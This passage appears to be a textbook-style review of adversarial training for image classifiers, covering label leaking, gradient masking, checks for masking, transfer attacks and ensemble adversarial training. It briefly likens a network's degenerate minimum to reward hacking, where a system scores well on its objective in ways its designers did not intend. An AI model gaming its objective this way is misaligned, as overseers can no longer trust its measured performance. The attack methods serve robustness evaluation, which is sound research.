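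Despite the advice to avoid the true label in training, *Gray-box Adversarial Training* prefers ordinary FGSM because it is a stronger attack on normally trained networks than the least-likely and random versions. In its experiments, FGSM also did the most damage to networks trained with any of the three, including those trained with FGSM. Extensive leaking would have made FGSM images the easiest for the FGSM-trained networks to classify, so FGSM training evidently does not always lead to it.

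In *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, Zhang and Wang (2019) regard label leaking as a typical problem of all attacks that use labels, including attacks aimed at a chosen class. Their method perturbs a group of training images together without using labels, based on how the network's internal representations of the images relate to one another.

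### Why iterative attacks do not leak

Kurakin and colleagues found that label leaking vanished when they used an iterative attack, even though such an attack can use the true label at every step. They suggest that many steps produce more varied and less predictable examples than a single step does, so the network has no simple pattern to learn. Mądry and colleagues similarly argue that FGSM produces such a restricted set of examples that a network can overfit to them. At large perturbation budgets, their FGSM-trained networks did poorly on clean images and had no robustness to PGD.

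The one-pixel example suggests another reason. Suppose an iterative attack moves the pixel of an image labelled +1 downwards in small steps. The score falls until u is about −0.29ε, where the gradient changes sign. The attack turns back if it passes this point, so it settles there, where the score is about −0.19ε and the network is wrong. The final pixel value is as predictable as under FGSM, but this doesn't help the network. To reduce its loss, it has to raise the score at the lowest point, and the next attack will move to wherever the score is lowest then. Recomputing the gradient prevents the overshoot that the network exploited under FGSM.

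### Leaking after training without true labels

Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, observed the effect in a network trained without perturbations built from true labels. They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 with step-LL, using random budgets of up to 16/255. Its accuracy was 92.3% on clean images, 86.0% under FGSM at 2/255, and 95.2% under FGSM at 16/255. They concluded that label leaking is a natural result of adversarial training, whether or not the training attack uses the true label.

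They explain this by the shape of the loss. They measured the correlation between the gradients at the clean image and the attacked image, averaged over 128 test images. In a smaller, 20-layer network trained with step-LL, the correlation fell faster along the FGSM direction than along random directions, and it was slightly negative for budgets between about 1/255 and 3/255. Where the correlation is negative, a longer step in the original direction tends to lower the loss again. The one-pixel network has an extreme form of this shape.

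They also found that the gradients at the step-LL image and the FGSM image stayed strongly correlated. Training against one attack should therefore also bend the loss along the path of the other. The ImageNet experiments contain a hint of this. When Kurakin and colleagues tested a step-LL-trained network with various one-step attacks, its accuracy under some of them rose with ε over part of the range, which they attributed to label leaking.

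Although training did not use the true label, the FGSM test still did, and this affected the results. At 16/255, the network of Na and colleagues scored 95.2% on FGSM images but 90.7% on step-LL images, which is below its clean accuracy. By the 2016 definition, at least 4.5% of the test labels had leaked. This is roughly what a loss that bends back would produce, because each attack would end up favouring the class it was directed away from. For FGSM that is the true class, and for step-LL it is the predicted class, whether or not the prediction is right.

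The gradient measurements are weaker evidence than the accuracies. The average correlation was slightly negative, and only at small budgets, whereas accuracy exceeded the clean level at 16/255. Na and colleagues offer the negative correlation only as a possible reason.

The two explanations are compatible. FGSM starts in a direction that raises the loss, so if a network misclassifies a clean image but classifies it correctly after the full step, the loss has usually risen and then fallen. Na and colleagues describe this rise and fall, and Kurakin and colleagues explain why training with true labels would reward it so strongly. Training with step-LL may reward it too, because the perturbation depends on the network's predictions, which are mostly correct on training images. With two classes, step-LL and FGSM are identical on every correctly classified image. With 1,000 classes, the least likely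 class gives much less information about the most likely one, which may be why leaking was so much weaker in the step-LL network on ImageNet.

### Why removing the leak did not make networks robust

Step-LL avoids leaking, but iterative attacks still defeated networks trained with it, so leaking is not the only fault of FGSM training. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) measured this more directly in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. They trained MNIST networks on FGSM examples at ε = 0.3, using the predicted label to avoid leaking. They then compared the losses that FGSM and a strong iterative attack reached on the same network.

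Adversarial training made FGSM much worse at finding the most harmful perturbation, even when it did not use the true label. On two convolutional networks, FGSM reached 17% and 25% of the iterative attack's loss after ordinary training, but 0% on both after adversarial training. On a fully connected network, the figure fell from 49% to 16%.

Whatever label the attack uses, it takes only a single step, so the network can still learn a curved loss surface that makes that step harmless. In the one-pixel example, replacing FGSM with step-LL lowers the measured accuracy from 100% to 50%. This matches the accuracy on clean images, so the result no longer looks suspicious, but the accuracy under a worst-case attack is still zero.

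## Gradient masking: how the network weakens the attack it is trained on

Kurakin and colleagues also tested their step-LL-trained ImageNet network against iterative attacks, which take many small steps instead of one large one. These attacks start at the clean image, move each pixel by one grey level per step and recompute the gradient at each step. At 16/255, they take 20 steps. One version moves towards the least likely class, as step-LL does, and the other moves away from the true class, as FGSM does. The table gives top-1 accuracy after 140,000 training steps.

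| Iterative attack | Training | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the least likely class | Ordinary | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Towards the least likely class | Step-LL | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Away from the true class | Ordinary | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Away from the true class | Step-LL | 77.4% | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

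The adversarially trained network was 73.9% accurate against a single step-LL step of 16/255, but only 1.5% accurate against twenty small steps towards the same target class. A network without adversarial training was 0.7% accurate against the twenty steps. At 2/255, adversarial training still helped a little against this iterative attack. When the iterative attack instead moved away from the true class, the adversarially trained network was less accurate than the ordinary one at every budget, by 1.4 to 2.9 percentage points. Its lower clean accuracy accounts for at most 0.9 points of that gap.

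### Two ways to reach a low training loss

Tramèr and colleagues trace this failure to the training objective. Single-step training minimises the loss only at the FGSM example x′. If the network is flexible enough, two very different kinds of solution make that loss as small as possible. One is a robust network, for which

L(θ, x′, y) ≈ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ 0,

so even the worst perturbation within the budget is harmless. The other is what Tramèr and colleagues call a degenerate minimum, for which

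L(θ, x′, y) ≪ max L(θ, x + δ, y).

Here the loss at x′ is small only because the linear approximation behind FGSM fits the network badly. Harmful perturbations exist, but the single step misses them. The training objective contains only the left-hand side, which is close to zero in both cases, so minimizing it does not favor the robust network. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designers did not intend.

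The degenerate solution is possible because the same weights determine both the classifier and the attack. As shown earlier, each update treats the adversarial image as fixed and lowers the loss there, so gradient descent does not directly train the attack to be harmless. The weights probably keep changing while the attack produces points with high loss, and settle once it produces harmless ones. They can settle even if other points in the allowed region are unsafe.

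Tramèr and colleagues found that perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks also fool undefended networks less often, so training had made the attack itself weaker. In ordinary overfitting, by contrast, a network would learn to recognise FGSM images without making them any less harmful to other networks.

### A one-pixel example

Take an image with a single pixel and a budget of 8/255. Let u be the change to the pixel in grey levels, and suppose that the loss of a two-class network is

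ℓ(u) = 0.10 + 0.01u for u ≥ −1,

ℓ(u) = 0.09 − 0.5(u + 1) for u < −1.

At the clean image, u = 0, the loss is 0.10 and the network gives the correct class a probability of about 90%. The loss rises very gently to the right, but to the left it dips for one grey level and then climbs 50 times as steeply.

FGSM computes the slope at u = 0, which is +0.01, and keeps only its sign. It therefore moves the pixel as far as it would for a slope of 0.5. The attack ends at u = +8, where the loss is 0.18 and the correct class still has a probability of about 84%. The highest loss within the budget is 3.59, at u = −8, where that probability is under 3%. Lowering the pixel by more than about 2.2 grey levels makes the network's prediction wrong, but FGSM raises it and reaches only 5% of the highest loss.

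Training on this FGSM example lowers the loss at u = +8 but does not directly lower it at u = −8. Training would begin to directly lower the loss at u = −8 only if an update happened to reverse the slope at u = 0, which would move the next attack there.

With a random start, the attack first moves the pixel by 4 grey levels in a random direction, then computes the gradient there and uses the remaining 4 levels for a gradient step. If the random move goes right, the attack ends at +8 again. If it goes left, the slope at u = −4 is −0.5, so the gradient step continues left and reaches the worst point, −8. The attack therefore succeeds half the time, and the chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 1 in 1,024.

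Taking smaller steps from the clean image would not help here, because each step would follow the same gentle slope to the right until the attack reached +8. Small steps did help in the one-pixel network used earlier to explain label leaking, because the gradient at the clean image pointed the right way and the full step went too far. Misdirection and overshooting are separate faults, and an attacker may need a random start to avoid the first and small steps to avoid the second. A real image has many thousands of pixels, so an iterative attack that starts in a poor direction has many other directions in which to recover. The attacks by Kurakin and colleagues succeeded without a random start.

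*Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (Carlini, 2018) similarly says that, in masking, the network learns to make the gradient point the wrong way locally "but changes nothing globally".

### Measurements on ImageNet networks

Tramèr and colleagues tested for the degenerate minimum on Kurakin and colleagues' Inception v3 network and on a larger network, Inception ResNet v2, which they trained by the same procedure. For 1,000 random test images, they divided the loss step-LL reached by the loss an iterative attack reached. The true maximum loss is unknown but is at least as high as the iterative attack's, so step-LL's share of the true maximum is at most the measured ratio.

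| | Inception v3, ordinary | Inception v3, step-LL training |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step loss as a share of the iterative loss | 19% | 7% |
| Cosine between single-step and iterative perturbations | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Average size of the input gradient | 0.10 | 0.17 |

For Inception ResNet v2, the share of the optimum loss that step-LL reached fell from 17% to 8%. The 19% in the paper's phrase "within 19% of the optimum loss" must also be a share, although the wording suggests a gap, because the paper calls the figure an approximation ratio and treats the fall to 7% as a worse approximation.

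Even before adversarial training, 19% is a poor result for a method that relies on linearity. Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless considered step-LL a good candidate for training. An image needs only a moderate loss to be misclassified, and an iterative attack can keep raising the loss long after that. Step-LL still caused a 69.6% error rate on the ordinary network at 16/256. The fall from 19% to 7% is therefore more informative than either number alone.

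The cosine measures how closely the directions of the two perturbations align. If both move every pixel by the full budget, a cosine of 0.13 means that they agree on the sign for 56.5% of the pixels, and a cosine of 0.02 means 51%. Two unrelated perturbations of an image with 150,528 input values typically have a cosine of about 0.003 in magnitude, so the trained network's gradient still carried a little information about the direction of the iterative attack, but much less than before.

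The average gradient grew from 0.10 to 0.17 while the single-step attack became less effective. This rules out the more welcome explanation that a single step achieves little because training made the loss nearly flat around each image. A nearly flat loss would have a tiny gradient. If the loss were linear, a larger gradient would normally make the same step raise the loss more, so the slope must change soon after the step begins.

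Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images to show this effect. One axis of each plot followed the signs of the trained network's gradient, and the other followed a perpendicular direction taken from another Inception network. The loss surface curved sharply close to the image, and the gradient there poorly predicted the loss farther away. The plots cover only a few images, so they don't show how common the effect is.

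Tramèr and colleagues also took 500 correctly classified images and, for each one, looked for up to 100 mutually perpendicular perturbations that fooled the network and pointed partly along its gradient. They built the candidates from regular Hadamard matrices, which are square grids of +1s and −1s whose rows are perpendicular to one another and have equal sums. If the loss were linear, each of k such perturbations would on average increase the loss by 1/√k as much as FGSM does, or a tenth as much for k = 100. No set of k perturbations of this kind can guarantee more.

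On the ordinary network, 30% of the images had more than 50 harmful directions. On the trained network at 10/256 and 16/256, about 80% of the images had none, while most of the others had at least 90. True robustness could also produce a count of zero, so this result is evidence of masking only because the iterative attacks fooled the network on nearly every image. The counts also suggest that masking varies from image to image, and that the gradient was still very useful for attacking a minority of them.

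### A random step before the gradient

If the gradient misleads only very close to the image, an attacker can move away from the image before computing it. Tramèr and colleagues turned this idea into an attack called R+FGSM:

x* = x + α sign(z),

x′ = x* + (ε − α) sign(∇ₓL(θ, x*, y)),

where z is random noise drawn from a normal distribution. The random step moves each pixel up or down by α, and the gradient step uses the rest of the budget. R+Step-LL does the same with the least likely class as its target. Both need only one gradient computation, like the attacks they modify.

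On a linear loss, the random step would weaken the attack, because the random changes would mostly cancel and, with α = ε/2, the gradient step would achieve only half the gain of a full FGSM step. So if R+FGSM beats FGSM, the loss cannot be linear within the budget. The table gives top-1 error rates on 10,000 random ImageNet test images, with a budget of 16/256 and α = ε/2.

| Network | Training | Step-LL | R+Step-LL | Two gradient steps |
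|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | Ordinary | 60.2% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3 | Step-LL | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ordinary | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Step-LL | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The random step raised the error rate of every network, but by far the most on the adversarially trained Inception v3, from 26.6% to 64.8%. On ordinary networks, part of the increase may come from the shorter gradient step, since step-LL at 16/255 already overshot on some images. On the trained network, the increase came from the new starting point, not the shorter step, because Kurakin and colleagues had tested it with step-LL at 8/255 from the clean image and its error rate was only 25.5%.

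On the adversarially trained Inception v3, a random step followed by a gradient step caused more errors than two gradient steps, 64.8% against 58.3%. Both attacks end with a gradient step, so the gradient at the image was a worse first step than a random direction. On Inception ResNet v2, two gradient steps remained the stronger attack after adversarial training, so masking was milder there.

The table also shows that adversarial training did more than distort the gradient. Compared with ordinary training, step-LL training lowered Inception v3's error rate from 80.0% to 64.8% under R+Step-LL, and from 86.3% to 58.3% under two gradient steps. Carlini's phrase "nothing globally" is therefore slightly too strong. Training did improve resistance to attacks somewhat stronger than the one it used, but this advantage had almost disappeared by 20 steps.

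R+FGSM is a useful diagnostic because it isolates the effect of the starting point with almost no extra computation. Training an MNIST network on R+FGSM examples gave it little protection against iterative attacks.

### Input dropout and a nearly linear network

Tramèr and colleagues also ran R+FGSM on their MNIST networks. The table gives error rates at ε = 0.3, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Architecture | Ordinary: FGSM | Ordinary: R+FGSM | FGSM training: FGSM | FGSM training: R+FGSM |
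|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, convolutional | 64.7% | 69.7% | 2.2% | 14.8% |
| B, convolutional with input dropout | 85.0% | 86.0% | 11.6% | 11.1% |
| B without input dropout | 75.7% | 74.1% | 4.3% | 40.6% |
| C, convolutional with tanh units | 81.8% | 81.8% | 3.7% | 17.1% |
| D, fully connected | 92.4% | 95.4% | 25.5% | 47.5% |

Architecture B drops a random 20% of its input values during training. After adversarial training, adding a random step to FGSM barely changed the error rate of the network with this input dropout, but raised the error rate of the one without it from 4.3% to 40.6%. Before adversarial training, FGSM reached 25% of the iterative attack's loss on the network with input dropout and 23% on the one without. After adversarial training, these figures fell to 8% and 1%.

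Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the random mask makes the training perturbations more varied, much as a randomised attack would. In the one-pixel example, the loss could keep the shape that made the attack harmless because every attack on the image started from the same point. Input dropout changes the starting point each time, so a small bend in the loss at one place no longer protects the network.

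Input dropout slowed training considerably, and the network that used it still had an 11.6% error rate under plain FGSM. It brought only marginal benefits to architectures A, C and D, and dropout in the middle layers did not help against this effect. Tramèr and colleagues did not try input dropout on ImageNet, where earlier work had found that it significantly reduces accuracy.

Architecture D, the fully connected network mentioned earlier, also tests the role of curvature. A linear network cannot curve its loss in a way that misdirects FGSM, so the degenerate minimum should be harder to reach for a nearly linear one. Tramèr and colleagues report that D was very close to linear after training. FGSM still reached 16% of the iterative loss on D, the highest share among the adversarially trained MNIST networks.

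They reasonably conclude that D is less prone to the problem, but it is not immune. Adversarial training still cut FGSM's share by two-thirds, and a random step raised the error rate by 22 percentage points. D also had the highest clean error of the adversarially trained networks, 2.6%, and the highest error under FGSM. A nearly linear network is less able both to weaken the attack and to become robust to it.

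### Gradient masking and true robustness

The general name for this failure is gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term for a defence that "does not have useful gradients" for generating adversarial examples. Robustness means that no perturbation within the budget changes a correct answer. Masking only makes harmful perturbations harder to find by following the network's gradients, so an attacker who finds them another way can still use them.

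Single-step training produces gradient masking without any mechanism designed to hide gradients, although *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines masking as a set of defence mechanisms that prevent a model from revealing meaningful gradients. Athalye and colleagues therefore distinguish masking that a network learns from "obfuscated gradients", which follow from the design of a defence. A designer can cause these by inserting an operation that has no derivative, adding randomness when the network classifies an image, or chaining so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They judged that one of the other two, training on PGD examples, did not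 rely on obfuscated gradients.

Masked gradients can also be exactly zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studied classifiers trained on voting data and found zero gradients in those that gave one of two classes a probability of exactly 1. It attributes the problem to the limited precision of computer arithmetic. When the correct class has a probability of 1, the input gradient of the usual loss is zero, so an attack that follows the gradient cannot change the input, however vulnerable the network is. A modified loss solved the problem. The adversarially trained Inception v3 instead had a larger gradient that pointed in a poor direction, so checking the gradient's size would not reveal every case of masking.

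*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes treating masking as a matter of degree and tracking it with metrics, much as validation accuracy tracks overfitting. The ImageNet measurements support this view. Step-LL reached 19% of the iterative loss on the network trained without adversarial examples and 7% on the adversarially trained one, and there is no obvious point between these values at which masking begins.

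### Checks for gradient masking

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, collected the standard checks in a guide that they intended to keep updating. Goodfellow, Kurakin and Mądry are among its co-authors. It warns against using FGSM as the only test, because FGSM was meant to demonstrate linearity and never to be a strong attack. It also warns against testing only with the attack used in training, even if that attack is a strong one. The checks most relevant to masking compare attacks whose order of strength is known in advance:

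- **Number of steps.** An iterative attack should cause more errors than a single step. Doubling the number of steps should then make no further difference, which shows that the attack has converged.
- **Size of the budget.** A larger budget should never reduce the number of errors, and a large enough one should bring accuracy down to guessing. With a budget of half the pixel range, an attacker can turn any image into solid grey.
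- **Random search.** Random perturbations should not find adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. The guide suggests testing about a hundred images with a few hundred thousand random samples each.
- **Attacks without the target's gradients.** Transfer attacks and attacks that only query the network's outputs should do worse than white-box gradient attacks, both on average and on nearly every single image.

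The step-LL-trained Inception v3 would have passed part of the first check, because iterative attacks caused far more errors than single-step attacks. That comparison detects when an iterative attack has become stuck, and here the iterative attack worked. But accuracy was 73.9% under the single-step attack and 1.5% under the iterative one, so the single-step result is almost no evidence of robustness.

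The adversarially trained network fails the budget check under step-LL, because its accuracy rose slightly when the budget increased from 2/255 to 8/255. The ordinary network fails the same check, so this sign is not specific to adversarial training. The adversarially trained network also fails the comparison with transferred attacks, which caused more errors than white-box step-LL.

In later evaluations, these checks have exposed misleading robustness results. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) points out that, in the original tests of a defence called Sabre, accuracy was higher under 100 steps of PGD than under one step of FGSM. PGD is the stronger attack, so the test must have been flawed. *Keep It Real* (2025) examined defences that compress and rebuild an image before classifying it. The attack worked about as well when random noise replaced one compression model's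 gradient, so the real gradient had given it little useful information. The study attributes that model's apparent robustness to gradient masking.

Passing a check for gradient masking is weaker evidence than failing one. *MemLoss* (2025) reports that more PGD steps and more random restarts barely lowered the accuracy of its CIFAR-10 network, and concludes that the network does not mask its gradients. The restarts are better evidence for this than the extra steps. In the one-pixel example, an attack from the clean image would stay at u = +8 however many steps it took and would appear to have converged, while random restarts would soon reach the other side.

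Gradient-free attacks have a similar weakness as a test for gradient masking. SPSA, one such attack, estimates the slope by evaluating the loss at randomly perturbed inputs. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) used it on classifiers that compare inputs with training examples, and on two neural networks. SPSA was weaker than PGD on all but one type of model, which the study interprets as a sign that only that type masks its gradients. For most models, however, SPSA used only 16 samples per gradient estimate. An attack that weak might do worse than PGD even when masking makes PGD perform badly, so the results are stronger evidence of masking in the one type than of its absence in the others.

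Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found a defence that shows none of the warning signs published by Athalye and colleagues but still depends on masking. The defence adds random noise inside the network, which learns the strength of the noise during training. They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes at 4/255 and attacked them with PGD-10, restarting the attack five times. Accuracy was 50.9% without the noise and 60.6% with noise in the weights. They then averaged the gradient over 25 random draws of the noise at every step, so that the attack followed the network's typical slope. Accuracy with the noise fell to 44.5%, below the 50.9% of the network without it.

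Carlini and colleagues warn that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and they ask evaluators to design attacks against the specific defence. Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, automated part of this work with six indicators that detect when an attack's optimisation has failed. But according to *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, no single procedure yet covers ordinary networks, randomised networks, models that combine several kinds of input, and AI agents. An ordinary image classifier trained on single-step examples is easier to evaluate because the likely faults are known. The gradient at the clean image may point the wrong way, and a full step may go too far. PGD with small steps and several random starts tests for both.

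## Transferred attacks and training on other models' examples

Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) that gradient masking distorts the loss near an image but leaves the boundaries between classes roughly where they were. An attacker can therefore compute the perturbation on a second model whose gradients aren't masked and apply it to the masked network. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries.

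In the one-pixel example of masking, FGSM followed the gentle slope at the clean image to u = +8, although the misclassified values lay on the negative side. Suppose an ordinary network has a similar boundary on the negative side, but its loss rises steadily from the clean image to that boundary. FGSM on the ordinary network moves the pixel to u = −8, where the masked network has a loss of 3.59 and gives the wrong answer. The attacker never uses the masked network's gradient, so the direction of that gradient doesn't matter.

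The 2014 MNIST results already hinted at this. Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained maxout network misclassified 17.9% of the FGSM examples computed on itself, but 19.6% of those computed on an ordinarily trained network. A worst-case white-box attack can't do worse than a transferred one, because a white-box attacker can use the transferred examples too. Examples from the adversarially trained network caused a 40.9% error rate on the ordinary network, compared with 89.4% for the ordinary network's own examples. Goodfellow and colleagues took the difference between 19.6% and 40.9% as a sign that the adversarially trained network was more robust. It was more robust, but the weakness of the examples computed on it may have contributed to the gap between 17.9% and 19.6%.

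### The 2016 argument for black-box safety

Kurakin and colleagues measured how well different attacks transfer between ImageNet models. They used two copies of Inception v3 with different random starting weights, a third copy with a different activation function, and Inception v4. For each pair of models, they attacked 1,000 random images on the source model. The transfer rate is the share of successful attacks on the source model that also fool the target model. The table gives top-1 results at 16/255.

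| Attack | Error on the source model | Transfer rate | Error on other models, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 62–70% | 47–59% | 45–55% |
| Iterative, away from the true class | 73–79% | 30–46% | 40–51% |
| Iterative, towards the least likely class | 99–100% | 9–15% | 27–35% |

The attack that best fooled the source model was the worst at fooling other models. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks overfit to the source model's parameters.

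Kurakin and colleagues concluded that the poor transfer of iterative examples gives "indirect robustness" against black-box attacks. An attacker without the target's gradients has to rely on transfer. Single-step examples transfer best, but the step-LL-trained network resisted them. Iterative examples defeated that network when the attacker computed them on it, but they transferred poorly.

The last column makes the premise about iterative attacks look weaker. There, the attacker alters every image without first checking which ones fool the source model, and the iterative attack away from the true class is only about five percentage points behind FGSM. The premise about the defended network has a larger flaw, because that network had resisted only single-step examples computed on itself. All four models in the transfer experiments were ordinary, so the experiments did not measure how single-step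 examples from another model affect the adversarially trained network.

### Testing the trained networks with other models' examples

Tramèr and colleagues computed step-LL examples at 16/256 on each of five networks and tested each set on all five, using 10,000 random ImageNet test images. The table gives top-1 error rates, with "adv." marking the networks trained on step-LL examples.

| Target | From Inception v4 | From Inception v3 | From Inception v3 adv. | From Inception ResNet v2 | From Inception ResNet v2 adv. |
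|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 60.2% | 39.2% | 31.1% | 36.6% | 30.9% |
| Inception v3 | 43.8% | 69.6% | 36.4% | 42.1% | 35.1% |
| Inception v3 adv. | 36.3% | 35.6% | 26.6% | 35.2% | 35.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 38.0% | 38.0% | 30.8% | 50.7% | 31.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2 adv. | 31.0% | 30.3% | 25.7% | 30.6% | 21.4% |

Each of the three ordinary networks makes the most errors on its own adversarial examples, whereas the two adversarially trained networks make fewer errors on their own examples than on those from any other source. The adversarially trained Inception v3 has an error rate of 22.0% on clean images. Its own examples raise that rate by 4.6 percentage points, while those from Inception v4 raise it by 14.3.

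Adversarial training helped against transferred examples, but far less than against white-box attacks. It lowered Inception v3's error on its own adversarial examples by 43 points, from 69.6% to 26.6%, but its error on Inception v4's examples by only 7.5 points, from 43.8% to 36.3%.

The table also shows that adversarial training weakened the attack. Examples made with ordinary Inception v3 cause a 39.2% error rate on Inception v4, while those made with the adversarially trained version cause 31.1%.

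Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern on MNIST. The adversarially trained architecture C had a 3.7% error rate on its own FGSM examples but 29.3% on those from architecture B. The exception was B with input dropout, which had shown little masking. Its error rate was 11.6% on its own examples and at most 8.9% on transferred ones.

Taking a random step before computing the gradient makes white-box attacks much stronger on networks with masked gradients, but it weakens transferred attacks. It reduced the error that Inception v4's examples caused on the adversarially trained Inception v3 from 36.3% to 31.4%. Adversarial training had not masked Inception v4's gradient, so the random step presumably used up part of the allowed perturbation for little benefit.

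### Ensemble adversarial training

If the trouble is that a network can weaken the examples it trains on, some of the examples should come from models it cannot change. This is the idea of ensemble adversarial training, which Tramèr and colleagues carried out on ImageNet as follows:

1. Take two or three networks that have already finished ordinary training, and keep their weights fixed.
2. For each batch of 16 images, choose a source at random from the fixed networks and the network in training.
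3. Compute step-LL examples on that source and replace half of the batch with them.
4. Update only the network in training.

When a fixed network generates the adversarial image x′, that image does not depend on the weights θ being trained. The network in training therefore cannot weaken the attack by curving its loss surface near the clean image, and can lower its loss on x′ only by classifying x′ better. It could still overfit to the perturbations that a few models produce, so the method has to be tested with examples from models not used in training.

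The fixed networks' gradients can be computed once for the whole training set. With three fixed networks, only one batch in four then needs a fresh attack, so each batch takes less computation on average than in ordinary single-step training. Tramèr and colleagues did not precompute these gradients. Their Inception v3 networks needed about 280 passes through the data, compared with 187 for the network of Kurakin and colleagues, partly because the examples were harder and the batches were smaller.

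They also adapted a guarantee from domain adaptation, the study of models that face data from a different source than their training data. For a network trained only on N examples from fixed models, the average training loss differs from the expected loss under a future attack by at most

D + 2R + O(√(ln(1/δ)/N)),

with probability at least 1 − δ. R measures the flexibility of the set of possible networks and goes to zero as N grows. D measures how differently the training attacks and the future attack affect those networks, and more data does not reduce it. For each training attack, one looks for the two networks whose rate of agreement changes most when the future attack replaces it, and D is the average of these changes. The theorem is therefore useful only if future attacks resemble the training attacks. It gives little assurance against a much stronger one.

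### Results against held-out models

Tramèr and colleagues tested the networks with five attacks, each transferred from three held-out models separately (Inception v4 and two ResNets) and from all three combined. The last column gives the highest error rate that any of these 20 attacks caused at a perturbation size of 16/256.

| Network | Training | Clean error | Own step-LL examples | Worst transferred attack |
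|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3 | Step-LL | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, two fixed models | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, three fixed models | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Step-LL | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ensemble, two fixed models | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

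Ensemble training lowered the highest error under transferred attacks by about seven points on both architectures, but it also lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 to 2.2 points. Adding a third fixed model improved Inception v3 by only another 0.6 points. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the main benefit comes from separating the attack from the network being trained, and that varying the source models adds little.

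On MNIST, the variety of fixed models sometimes mattered more. Training on examples from one fixed model raised the worst transferred error on the fully connected architecture D from 32.5% to 38.6%, while using three lowered it to 29.8%. On architecture C, the error fell from 29.3% to 17.2% with one model and to 14.5% with three.

Adding a third fixed model also raised Inception v3's error on its own step-LL examples from 30.0% to 43.3%. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to such examples making up a quarter of training instead of a third. Another likely reason is that the attack regained some strength. Step-LL reached 13% of the iterative attack's loss with two fixed models and 18% with three, compared with 7% after ordinary step-LL training and 19% with no adversarial training. On Inception ResNet v2, ensemble training raised the figure from 8% to 14%. Two gradient steps were also again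 more effective than a random step followed by one gradient step.

These measurements are the method's most lasting result because they support both the gradient masking explanation and the remedy. When most of the adversarial examples used in training were generated on other models, the trained network's gradients became more informative.

More informative gradients did not make the networks robust to white-box attacks. Under iterative and random-start attacks, their error rates were about as high as those of the step-LL-trained Inception v3. The network being trained cannot weaken the examples that fixed models supply, but those examples are not the worst ones for it. Tramèr and colleagues note that a black-box attacker who can see the network's confidence scores might also exploit this weakness by estimating the gradient from repeated queries and then using the random-start attack.

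### The NIPS 2017 competition

In 2017, Google Brain organised a competition in which teams submitted attacks and defences for ImageNet-like images, with budgets between 4/255 and 16/255. The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2, included as a baseline defence, came first among 70 defences in the first development round. Its accuracy averaged 95.3% over all attacks, compared with 89.9% for the second-placed defence.

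Tramèr and colleagues then released the network publicly. In the final round, it came 56th among 107 defences, with an average score of 77.3% and 1.9% accuracy against the most harmful attack, according to the competition report by Kurakin and colleagues. The two rounds are not a fair comparison of transfer robustness, because attackers in the final round could use the network's own gradients, as the winning attack did. Other teams' attacks had also improved.

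Many of the leading defences built on the released network. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) describes the winning defence, which removed noise from each image before passing it to four classifiers, two of them ensemble-trained. Its accuracy averaged 95.3% but fell to 11.8% against one attack. The defence with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, randomly altered images before passing them to the released network.

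### Stronger transfer attacks

The winning attack also undermined the 2016 premise that iterative attacks transfer poorly. Dong, Liao and colleagues describe it in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017). An ordinary iterative attack follows each new gradient and can end up at a point that is harmful only to the source model. The momentum attack instead keeps a running total of the gradients,

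gᵗ⁺¹ = μgᵗ + ∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)/‖∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)‖₁,

and moves each pixel according to the sign of gᵗ⁺¹. With μ = 1, every past gradient counts equally once scaled to the same size, so a bend peculiar to one point has less influence on the direction. From Inception v3 to Inception v4 at 16/255, FGSM had a success rate of 28.2%, the ordinary iterative attack 22.8% and the momentum attack 48.8%.

When the attacker used several source models, the iterative attack transferred better than FGSM even without momentum. Dong and colleagues averaged the class scores of three ordinary networks and attacked the average. On a held-out Inception v3, FGSM succeeded on 45.7% of images and the ordinary iterative attack on 72.1%. A perturbation that fools several models is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of any one of them.

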